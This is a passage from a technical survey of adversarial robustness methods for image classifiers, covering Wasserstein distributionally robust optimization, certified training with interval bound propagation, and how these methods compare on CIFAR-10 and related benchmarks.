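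They also derive a lower bound, using the fact that an attacker can move a small share of the probability very far. Moving a hundredth of it by 100ε gives the same average distance as moving all of it by ε. Over such distances, the slope that matters is the slope in regions that extend to infinity. If the steepest direction of the steepest region continues forever inside that region, the two bounds match and the certificate is exact. Le and colleagues show that the bounds match for a classifier with two inputs and eight hidden units. They say that checking every region is impractical for realistic networks.

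They extend the bounds to smooth networks, including Transformers. The upper bound is sound, but their estimate of it can grow exponentially with depth for Transformers. The lower bound cannot hold in general as they state it, because it grows without limit in proportion to the budget, whereas a smooth network with bounded class scores has a bounded loss.

Their attack is more immediately useful. It estimates how far each image is from the nearest misclassification and uses the shared budget on the closest ones, moving only part of an image's probability if necessary. The record CIFAR-10 model from Bartoldson and colleagues scores 73.71% under AutoAttack. With the same nominal budget of 8/255, it scored 46.46% under this attack in a Wasserstein-2 ball and 32.90% in a Wasserstein-1 ball. Under the earlier shared-budget version of PGD, it scored 58.71% in the Wasserstein-2 ball.

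Le and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks significantly overestimate robustness, but it seems fairer to say that the benchmarks measure robustness to a narrower threat. Reducing accuracy from 93.68% to 32.90% means changing the answer on about 61% of the data. An average budget of 8/255 therefore allows about 13/255 for each changed answer, which is more than the fixed limit of 8/255 that the model was trained to withstand.

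Even an exact Lipschitz constant can overestimate how much the worst-case loss rises. Le and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals |x| up to a distance of 1 from zero and rises half as fast beyond that. The constant is 1, but for a data point at 2 the worst-case loss rises by only ε/2.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) avoids this by measuring how much the loss can rise within each distance t of any data point. The height at ε of the lowest concave curve above these values bounds the rise in average loss under a Wasserstein-1 limit of ε. In the example, the loss can rise by t/2 within distance t, so the bound is exactly ε/2. The result needs neither a smooth loss nor a finite Lipschitz constant, and a modified version covers other Wasserstein distances. Finding the exact curve for a deep network would again mean solving the worst-case problem around each point, so Chu replaces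 it with a looser estimate calculated layer by layer.

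## Moving and sampling a whole worst-case distribution

Searching separately around each training point requires a new search for every image, and each search returns only one worst case, although an image may have several quite different weaknesses. Researchers have addressed the first problem by learning a transport map, a function that moves any point to its worst-case position, and the second by drawing random samples from a worst-case distribution around each point.

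### FlowDRO and the case for a continuous distribution

When the data are a finite list of points, the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is also a finite list of points. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object to this for two reasons. The standard exact method solves a linear program whose number of variables grows with the square of the number of training points, so 5,000 images need about 25 million variables. A robust detector built from the solution is defined only at the training points, so it can't be applied to any other test point.

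FlowDRO assumes that the data come from a continuous distribution. By Brenier's theorem, a classical result in optimal transport, the optimal way to turn this distribution into another sends each point to a single destination, so FlowDRO can search over functions instead of distributions. It builds the function from a sequence of neural networks, each of which moves the points a little further, and trains them one after another to raise the model's loss. The trained function also works on new points.

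These networks therefore count as attacker networks. Xu and colleagues expect FlowDRO to be more stable than a GAN because it has no discriminator and no inner loop. This is plausible while the model under attack stays fixed, as it does in the problem they mainly address. If the model is also trained, two sets of weights are again optimized for opposing objectives, as in a GAN.

### Moving the data and the model together

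Cheng and colleagues, two of whom had worked on FlowDRO, keep the transport map but take the neural network out of the search. For a model θ and a map T, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,T(x),y\big)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big].$$

T can be any function with finite average squared length, so on a training set it is simply a list of new positions, one for each example. Cheng and colleagues call these positions particles. Their algorithm updates the particles and the model in a single loop:

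1. Place a particle v<sub>i</sub> at every training point x<sub>i</sub>.
2. Draw a batch, and move each of its particles one step uphill, by η times ∇<sub>v</sub>L − λ(v<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>).
3. Move the model's weights one step downhill, by τ times the average gradient of the loss at the batch's particles.
4. Train a separate network T<sub>φ</sub> to copy the particles' moves.
5. Draw the next batch, leaving all other particles where they are.

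The particle step is the same as in Sinha and colleagues' WRM, but the particles keep their positions between batches and take one step at a time, whereas WRM restarts every search from x. Both updates use gradients at the same weights and particles, so one backward pass can supply both gradients, and an update need not take much more computation than in ordinary training. However, the algorithm has to store a moved copy of every training example, much as FGSM-PGI stores old perturbations. Random crops and flips, which are common in image training, would complicate this because they change x from one pass to the next.

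The copying network minimises a squared error over the batch B:

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\|T_\varphi(x_i)-v_i\|^2 .$$

The network that moves new points is not an attacker network, because its weights never receive a gradient from the model's loss. The model doesn't train on the network's outputs either, so deleting the network would leave the model's training unchanged and remove only the ability to move new points. The network can start learning before the particles have settled, since their current positions are already useful targets.

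### What the convergence theorem requires

Cheng and colleagues prove that this kind of gradient descent-ascent converges under three main conditions. The gradient of the loss must not change faster than some constant M as the weights or the data change. The search around almost every data point must have a single best position v\*, and must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Writing h for the loss minus the distance penalty, this condition is

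$$\tfrac12\|\nabla h(v)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\big(h(v^*)-h(v)\big).$$

The PL condition requires the slope to be steep wherever h is far below its maximum, so gradient ascent can't stop on a plateau or a lower peak. Strongly concave functions always satisfy the condition, and so do some functions that curve upwards in places.

The remaining condition is that the particles' step size should be about 1/l and the model's about 1/(κ²l), where l = M + λ and κ = l/μ. The algorithm then takes at most on the order of κ²l/ε² updates to reach weights where the slope of the true worst-case objective is at most ε.

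Weak penalties make training slow because the model's steps should then be much smaller than the particles'. Suppose M = 1 and the search is only concave enough to give μ = λ − 1. With λ = 2, κ is 3 and the model's steps should be about 9 times smaller. With λ = 1.1, κ is 21 and the factor is about 441. A small example shows why the model has to move slowly. With one data point at 0 and the loss θv, training is the earlier xy game with a penalty for moving y. For small steps, the two players spiral inwards only if the model's step size τ is less than λ.

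Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the theorem covers every value of λ, including penalties too weak to make the search concave. It still requires the PL condition, however, which may not hold when the penalty is weak. For example, a search with two peaks of different heights violates the condition, because the slope is zero at the lower peak. Cheng and colleagues concede that the condition is somewhat strong, and suggest that a similar inequality that holds on average over the data might be enough.

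They also prove similar rates with the roles reversed, so that the model adapts quickly and the data move slowly. One version requires the loss, averaged over the moved data, to be strongly convex in the weights throughout training. Another replaces the particles' gradient step with a proximal step, which solves a small optimisation problem. This version needs a different condition on how the weights and the data interact. The reversal changes the problem to finding a distribution that is hard even for a model fitted to it. The two problems share stationary points but can have different solutions.

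Convergence to a stationary point is a fairly weak guarantee. It means only that a very small change to either the model or the data would bring no noticeable gain. For example, with the earlier loss v²/2, a data point at 0 and λ = 0.5, the slope at 0 is zero, so the particle never moves, although the penalised loss grows without limit in both directions. The PL condition excludes this example, but an experimenter can't tell from vanished gradients alone whether something similar has happened. The theorem also assumes exact gradients over the full data distribution, so it doesn't cover small batches, the error from having finitely many examples, or the copying network.

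### Experiments on points, digits and photographs

The cleanest test used a regression problem with 200 two-dimensional points. With λ = 2, the single-loop algorithm took 751 model updates and 751 gradient evaluations for the particles. A version that completed the search before each model update took 752 updates but 1,078 gradient evaluations. Both reached the same solution. With λ = 1, they took 640 and 643 updates, and the single loop again used fewer gradient evaluations.

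The saving is modest because the comparison method started each search from the previous solution, so it needed up to eight gradient evaluations per search at first but only about one later. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reusing the particles' positions, and less from cutting the inner loop to one step.

The step sizes mattered less than the theorem suggests. In the runs above, the step size was 0.4 for the particles and 0.2 for the model. With these swapped, the algorithm converged in 373 updates at λ = 2, about half as many as before. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the need for a slow model could be an artefact of the proof.

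The image experiments worked in the latent space of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. Distances between these lists should reflect the content of images better than distances between pixels. The MNIST experiment used 1,000 training digits, encoded as 32 numbers each, and the CIFAR-10 experiment used 2,000 photographs, encoded as 256 numbers each. Both ran for 20,000 batches of 500, or 10,000 passes through the digits and 5,000 through the photographs. The updates used momentum and equal step sizes for the model and particles, so the theorem does not apply to them.

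The gradients shrank steadily for both datasets, and the copying error fell at about the same pace. The copying network also generalised to test digits, changing them in much the same way as the particle search had changed the nearest training digits.

However, Cheng and colleagues do not report robust accuracy. Their results are gradient sizes, copying errors and pictures, which show that the algorithm converges and produces plausible hard images, but not that the trained classifier resists attacks. Some labels may also be wrong, because many of the pictured digits deform towards another class, as judged by the initial classifier. If a 4 really turns into a 9, training the classifier to keep calling it a 4 teaches it something false. Keeping each image within a small ball around its original pixels limits this risk, but a weak penalty on movement in latent space may not.

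### Sampling several worst cases for each input

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, look for a spread of bad points around each input. Their method, GF-DRO, uses a transport cost with an added entropy term, which favours spreading the data out. Earlier work on this cost, known as Sinkhorn DRO, had shown that the worst-case distribution around x then has a formula:

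$$q(v\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{s}\Big[L(\theta,v,y)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v-x\|^2\Big]\Big).$$

The temperature s controls how spread out the distribution is. In Xu and Zhu's CIFAR-10 experiments s is 0.25, so a point whose penalised loss is 0.25 lower than another's is about 2.7 times less likely. As s approaches zero, nearly all the probability concentrates where the penalised loss is highest.

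The formula gives only relative probabilities, and no simple recipe draws samples from such a distribution in thousands of dimensions. GF-DRO uses a standard approximation, in which particles climb the penalised loss while random noise shakes them:

1. Start eight particles at the image x, with equal weights.
2. Move each particle by η(∇<sub>v</sub>L − λ(v − x)) + √(2ηs) ξ, where ξ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise.
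3. Increase the weights of particles with a high penalised loss and reduce the others.
4. If a particle's weight falls below a threshold, move it to the position of another particle and split their combined weight equally.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 20 times on CIFAR-10, then update the model on the weighted average of the particles' gradients.

With a single particle and no noise, the procedure is WRM. The noise lets a particle leave a minor peak that would trap gradient ascent, and the reweighting shifts weight away from particles stuck in poor regions. Xu and Zhu test WGF-DRO, which uses only noise, and WFR-DRO, which also reweights the particles.

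In a two-dimensional example, Xu and Zhu trained a small ReLU network on 200 points from two interlocking crescents, with 90% of the points in one class, then fixed the network and searched for worst cases. WRM's particles stayed close to the original points, while the noisy particles crossed the decision boundary, including some that had started far from it.

Other ways of keeping the particles apart worked less well. In one variant, particles repel each other instead of receiving noise, but with few particles the repulsion was too weak to keep them apart. This variant was about as robust as WRM on features extracted from CIFAR-10 images. Another variant uses rejection sampling, which proposes random points and discards most of the unlikely ones. It needs a smooth loss and a strong penalty, and it was hardly more robust than ordinary training.

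Xu and Zhu also give a convergence guarantee that assumes a log-Sobolev inequality instead of concavity. This inequality plays roughly the same role for sampling as the PL condition does for optimisation. It again allows some searches that are not concave, but the bound on sampling time worsens as the inequality's constant shrinks, which happens when noise rarely carries particles from one peak to another.

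### GF-DRO on CIFAR-10

The main experiment fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 for 20 epochs with λ = 10. The baselines were ordinary training, WRM and the dual method. The dual method is an earlier algorithm for Sinkhorn DRO that draws random points near each image and uses them to estimate the worst-case loss. The table gives test error under PGD, averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations of at most 2.3 points.

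| Method | Clean | ℓ2, 0.005 | ℓ2, 0.01 | ℓ2, 0.015 | ℓ∞, 0.005 | ℓ∞, 0.01 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.35% | 25.79% | 55.38% | 78.32% | 36.34% | 72.46% | 90.67% | 19 |
| WRM | 6.27% | 22.27% | 47.76% | 71.24% | 31.26% | 65.07% | 86.35% | 195 |
| Dual method | 14.12% | 19.21% | 25.33% | 32.00% | 21.42% | 30.19% | 39.74% | 85 |
| WGF-DRO | 12.09% | 16.47% | 21.81% | 27.70% | 18.48% | 26.18% | 35.02% | 711 |
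| WFR-DRO | 11.10% | 15.39% | 20.63% | 26.73% | 17.31% | 25.18% | 34.06% | 1,022 |

The attacks are weaker than usual. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the strongest ℓ∞ attack allows changes of just under 4/255, less than half the standard 8/255. The ℓ2 strengths are presumably fractions of the images' average length, as in Xu and Zhu's experiment on extracted features, because a change of absolute length 0.015 would be far too small to cause 78% errors.

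Within this range, WFR-DRO made the fewest errors under every attack. Most of its lead over WRM comes from the noise, and reweighting adds about one point. But an epoch took over five times as long as with WRM and twelve times as long as with the dual method. The dual method came within about six points of WFR-DRO under every attack.

The size of the noise suggests that much of the improvement could come simply from training on noisy images. Where the loss is flat, step 2 spreads each pixel value around its original with a standard deviation of about √(s/λ), which is 0.16 with these settings, or ten times the strongest ℓ∞ change in the table on the same pixel scale. The dual method draws its random points with the same spread, and it is also far more robust than WRM. Training on noisy images can make a classifier less sensitive to small changes, but it can also raise clean error, which rose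 from 6% to between 11% and 14% for all three noisy methods. Xu and Zhu did not compare GF-DRO with training on plain Gaussian noise, so it is unclear how much the search for worst cases adds.

WRM helped very little in these experiments. On MNIST it was no better than ordinary training. At an ℓ∞ strength of 0.10, its error was 11.54%, compared with 11.05% for ordinary training and 7.41% for WFR-DRO. Sinha and colleagues, in contrast, got good MNIST results with a smooth network and a penalty chosen to keep most searches concave.

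Xu and Zhu also moved photographs of faces in a 512-dimensional latent space, using a gender classifier. The three heaviest particles for one photograph gave visibly different faces, a variety that a pointwise search cannot provide. But as with the deformed digits, some of these faces appear to have changed in the attribute the classifier should recognise, in this case gender.

### Swapping and untangling the moves

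The GF-DRO tables omit standard adversarial training. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues include both GF-DRO and standard adversarial training, along with two methods of their own. Their two methods are based on the fact that, under the best transport map, exchanging destinations among points cannot shorten the total squared distance.

Separate searches can break this rule. In one example, gradient ascent moves the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), and the squared distances add up to 36.6. If the two points swapped destinations, the total would fall to 28.0 and the losses would stay the same, so the attack would score higher. The Monge gap is the average squared distance wasted in this way. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the search falls short of the true worst case by at least λ/2 times this gap.

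Multi-start particle ascent (MPA) repairs the moves without a second network. For each batch, it alternates between moving every particle uphill on its own penalised loss for several steps and assigning each image whichever particle in the batch gives that image the highest penalised loss. Several images may receive the same particle. An image stuck at a minor peak can therefore move to a better one reached by another image's particle.

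If every climb runs to convergence, MPA settles after finitely many rounds. With a large enough batch, it also comes arbitrarily close to the global maximum with high probability, whatever the value of λ. The proof relies on the batch having starting points near every important peak. That is realistic in two dimensions, but covering the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image could take an impossibly large batch. The reassignment step also compares every image with every particle, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size.

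The other method, ICNN-DRO, uses an attacker network, because it trains a network to raise the classifier's penalised loss. The network is input-convex, meaning that its restricted weights guarantee that its output is a convex function of its input. Its gradient serves as the transport map, since the gradient of a convex function never produces wasteful crossings. A baseline called NN-DRO trains an ordinary network in the same way. It resembles the method of Cheng and colleagues but omits the particles, so its results are not evidence about that method.

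The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. SDRO is the dual method from the previous table.

| Method | Attacker network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Monge gap | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | – | – |
| Standard adversarial training | no | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 0.00081 | 659 |
| Separate particle searches | no | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 0.00080 | 1,320 |
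| SDRO | no | 90.00% | 53.12% | 49.61% | 0.00137 | 6,241 |
| WFR-DRO | no | 91.03% | 53.28% | 50.37% | 0.00563 | 6,396 |
| MPA | no | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 0.00047 | 3,612 |
| NN-DRO | yes | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 0.00325 | 11,051 |
| ICNN-DRO | yes | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 0.0000001 | 4,037 |

WFR-DRO had one point more clean accuracy than standard adversarial training and practically the same accuracy under AutoAttack, but it took almost ten times as long to train. MPA gained about four points over standard adversarial training and took five and a half times as long, while ICNN-DRO gained about seven points and took six times as long. MPA and ICNN-DRO also had small gaps between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, so hidden gradients are unlikely to explain their gains.

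It is less clear that better transport explains it. The two most robust methods have the smallest Monge gaps, but the other methods don't follow this pattern. WFR-DRO is more robust than separate searches, even though its gap is seven times as large. The gaps are also tiny. If they are in the same units as the attack limit, separate searches waste 0.0008 in transport cost, compared with a
total transport cost of 0.25 for a full-length move. The gap is only a lower bound on the search's shortfall, so a small gap doesn't prove that the search is good. Still, removing so little waste should not by itself add several points of accuracy. Swapping also seems unlikely to help much with photographs, because they are much further apart than the distance any of them moves.

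All the robust accuracies in this comparison are low. RobustBench's leaderboard for the same ℓ2 limit lists a ResNet-50 trained on PGD examples in 2019 at about 69% under AutoAttack, more than eleven points above ICNN-DRO. Differences in network size and training length may explain the gap, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues were not trying to build the strongest model. Still, a gain over a weak baseline may shrink or disappear when the baseline is well tuned.

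MPA did best on a different test, which used images with noise, blur and other ordinary damage. It averaged 83.23% accuracy, compared with 82.77% for ICNN-DRO, 81.92% for ordinary training and 79.89% for standard adversarial training. Methods that train on worst cases often lose accuracy on such images, as standard adversarial training did here.

The two methods also performed best on a pole-balancing task with uncertain pole mass and length. ICNN-DRO kept the pole up longest in every variant, including those with poles heavier or shorter than any in training, and MPA came second. Only two numbers are uncertain, so the training points lie close together and one point can easily be moved to a peak found from another.

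## Training on a proven bound instead of an example

Even a thorough search for worst-case data can miss the true maximum loss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from MNIST. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no change within ε = 0.1 that made a small network misclassify one image of an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limit found a change that made the network classify it as a two. Mądry and colleagues had conceded that such isolated maxima might exist.

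Bound propagation trains on an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas the loss on any one altered image is only a lower bound. For each class, it computes a range that is certain to contain every score the network could give inside the ball around an image. Training then uses the worst scores in those ranges, without ever producing an altered image. Unlike You and Lee's quadratic bound, this bound covers every permitted change at once. Researchers call the approach certified training because the same calculation can prove that a network is robust on a given image.

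### Interval bound propagation

The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the network with an interval. It describes an interval by its centre μ and its radius r. For the input, the centres are the original pixel values and every radius is ε. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are necessary because an attacker can move each input in whichever direction does more harm.

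Suppose a unit has weights (1, −2) and inputs (0.5, 0.2) that can each vary by up to ε = 0.1. The centre of its output range is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the radius is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the output lies between −0.2 and 0.4. For a single linear layer this range is exact, and the radius is the same ε‖w‖₁ as in the formula for a linear classifier.

The next step is usually a ReLU, which never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the ends of the new interval. The interval from −0.2 to 0.4 becomes 0 to 0.4, with centre 0.2 and radius 0.2, and goes into the next linear layer. The same steps repeat up to the class scores.

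The intervals become loose because IBP doesn't track how values depend on each other. If a network computes a value between −0.1 and 0.1 and subtracts a copy of it from the original, the result is always 0. IBP treats the two copies as independent, so its interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Gowal and colleagues avoid this error in the last layer by subtracting one class's weights from the other's and bounding the difference in scores directly, rather than bounding the two scores separately and comparing them.

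### From intervals to a training loss

The loss uses the lower end of the interval for the correct class and the upper end for every other class. Suppose the correct score lies between 1.2 and 2.0 and the only other score lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The lowest correct score, 1.2, is above the highest wrong one, 0.9, so no permitted change can alter the answer. Those two scores give a cross-entropy loss of 0.55, compared with 0.31 at the centres of the intervals. No single image in the ball may produce both scores, but the loss is still a valid upper bound because cross-entropy rises whenever the correct score falls or a wrong score rises.

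This takes little compute. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per epoch for IBP training, 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for training with seven PGD steps. An earlier certified method with a tighter bound took two minutes per epoch.

Training fails, however, if it starts with the full radius. In a layer with 100 inputs and random weights of 0.1 or −0.1, inputs with a typical size of 1 produce outputs with a typical size of about 1, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Radii are never negative and can't cancel, so each such layer makes the intervals ten times as wide. After a few layers the bound is useless, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is probably to shrink the weights until the network hardly responds to its input.

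Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly. They also start with the ordinary loss alone and shift weight to the worst-case loss until the two count equally. The final training radius can be larger than the test radius, which often improves the result.

During training, the network adapts to the bound. Gowal and colleagues compared the share of images that IBP alone could certify with the share that an exact solver could certify. For their CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the shares were 31.56% and 32.04%, so IBP's crude intervals were enough to certify almost every image that the solver could. The gap was wider at ε = 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

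IBP training greatly lowers clean accuracy on harder data. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255, the IBP network classified 15.96% of clean images correctly, compared with 51.16% for the same network with ordinary training. The IBP network's certified accuracy was 6.13%.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

The intervals are a convex relaxation, which replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a simpler region that contains it. IBP uses a box. Tighter relaxations use sloping lines above and below the graph and trace each bound back to the original pixels, so two copies of the same value can cancel. One would expect the extra precision to help training.

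Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that training with a tighter relaxation usually lowers certified accuracy. They trained networks with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the same relaxation used to train it. The tightness score in the table measures how much each relaxation could certify on one ordinarily trained MNIST network, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation. The last two columns give certified accuracy after certified training, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

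| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity to weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with a strictly tighter relaxation as with a looser one, so the problem must come from the optimisation. They attribute it to two properties of the loss.

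One problem is that the proven bound can jump when the network's weights change slightly. Suppose a single pixel value x lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w near 0, the true minimum is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with either a flat line at zero or a line equal to the ReLU's input, depending on which fits better. Just below w = 0, it chooses the flat line and gets the correct lower bound of 1. Just above w = 0, it switches to the sloping line, and the lower bound drops to about 0, although the network has hardly changed. The gradient on either side of w = 0 does not reflect this jump.

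The other property is sensitivity. If the input to a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, DeepZ bounds the output with lines of slope u/(u − l). Both l and u depend on the weights of earlier layers, so the bounds become ratios of polynomials that grow more complicated in later layers, and gradient descent can get stuck in many places. With IBP, the output bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights.

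Five relaxations are not much evidence, particularly since only IBP has both good properties. An experiment by Jovanović and colleagues is more convincing. They widened the intervals before every ReLU by a constant, which gave 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. In another version, they widened the intervals by a smaller amount that jumped as the weights changed, so the bound was strictly tighter but discontinuous. Certified accuracy rose to 81.8% when there were few jumps, but fell to 57.0% (with a standard deviation of 12.9 points over four seeds) when there were very many. A tighter bound can therefore be worth a few discontinuities, but a large number makes training much worse.

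### Mixing bounds with attacks

Some methods combine relaxations. CROWN-IBP bounds the early layers with intervals, uses CROWN only for the final bound, and usually shifts to plain IBP as training proceeds. Jovanović and colleagues note that this hybrid can often outperform IBP.

The leading methods now go further and mix the bound with an attack. The true worst-case loss lies somewhere between PGD's loss and IBP's. MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average,

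$$\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}},$$

with α between 0 and 1. SABR uses PGD to find a harmful point and then propagates intervals from a small box around that point, instead of from the whole ball. A smaller box gives much narrower intervals, so the network doesn't have to give up as much accuracy to keep them under control.

Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound, so training no longer provides a proof. A separate program, called a verifier, has to do that afterwards. It splits a hard problem into cases and bounds each one until it has settled them all or runs out of time. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the published certified accuracy is 51.35% with a quick check and 63.24% with a full verifier, but the full verifier takes more computing time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports 1,311 hours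 of verification for its MTL-IBP networks in this setting, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds per image cut the total to 208 hours and led to the same conclusions.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Certified training has many settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report a single combination. Kaulen and colleagues suspected that this made comparisons unreliable. They ran an automated search over the settings of four methods, with 300 trials per method and benchmark, looking for the best certified accuracy at each level of clean accuracy. The table gives clean and then certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The earlier figures come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark in which the methods were already systematically tuned.

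| Method | 2/255, earlier | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, earlier | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

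Mixing in attacks clearly helps at 2/255, where SABR and MTL-IBP beat IBP by more than eight points in certified accuracy and ten in clean accuracy. At 8/255 the four methods are nearly level, and plain IBP, the oldest, is among the best choices for someone who puts clean accuracy first. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at the larger radius has stalled.

They also retrained the four methods with published settings and attacked the resulting networks. At 8/255, accuracy under attack was between 35.68% and 38.77%. Even a perfect verifier could not certify more than that, so certified accuracy is low mainly because the networks are not very robust. Better proofs would add only a few points.

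Certified training is stable across random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most about half a point over three seeds. But all the figures in the table are somewhat inflated, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images. They did this to stay comparable with earlier work, where the practice seems to be common. When they instead held out a fifth of the training images to choose settings, all four methods did worse at 2/255, though some of that drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

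### Learning from a robust teacher

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) keeps the IBP loss but changes the attack half of the mixture. Its method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network with PGD, then trains a student of the same design on the IBP loss and a distillation loss. For the distillation loss, PGD alters an image to fool the student, and the student learns to give it the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original.

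The usual loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct score and the others grows, however large the gap already is. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target instead. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the student's scores should differ by log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother, though they don't test that explanation separately.

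| Benchmark | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
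| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

This is a useful comparison of certified and standard adversarial training because the teacher and student have the same architecture. At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is about 20 points lower than the teacher's and its robust accuracy five points lower, but it can be proven robust on nearly every image that AutoAttack could not break. The teacher's zeros come from only ten images per benchmark, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds. They show that proofs for the teacher are out of reach, but they don't show whether the images are vulnerable.

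Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy of any ReLU network on all their benchmarks, but they compared AD-CERT with figures from before Kaulen and colleagues' retuning. AD-CERT leads the retuned MTL-IBP by only about half a point on CIFAR-10 at either radius. It has no lead on Tiny ImageNet, where the retuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% certified accuracy with almost the same clean accuracy. SortNet, whose architecture prevents its outputs from changing faster than its inputs, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, considerably higher than any of these networks.

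The network with the highest certified accuracy is not always the most robust to actual attacks. Melis and colleagues reran CC-DIST, a rival distillation method, in their own set-up at a perturbation radius of 2/255. AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy (65.20% against 59.80%), but CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%). The gap in certified accuracy is probably exaggerated because both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-DIST's published certified accuracy is 64.60%.

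### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make deployed systems secure. A certificate proves that the predicted class stays the same within some distance of an input, but not that the prediction is right or that nobody has already tampered with the input. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything gets a certificate for every input. An image that an attacker has pushed well inside the wrong class can also get one.

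This objection matters when a model is deployed, because nobody knows the correct label then. It doesn't affect certified accuracy on a benchmark, which counts only correctly classified images.

The attacker may also ignore the norm that the certificate covers. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 rules out ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.03, which is a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10. Rotations and shifts of the image fall outside both limits. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by showing where searching is pointless, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

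Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but fear that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences. This is a criticism of how researchers present certificates more than of the training method. A more serious concern about certified training is that its proofs may not justify the loss of accuracy. Someone who expects only the kind of attacks AutoAttack simulates would be better off with the PGD-trained teacher in the table above, which is more accurate both with and without an attack.

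### Bounding an agent's worst case

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over many steps and tries to collect as much reward as possible. An attacker who slightly alters what the agent observes can do lasting damage, for example by steering it towards a hazard several steps away. The strongest earlier defences, ATLA and PA-ATLA, alternate between training the agent and training a second agent to attack it. The second agent has to learn from its own experience in the environment, so training takes much more computation.

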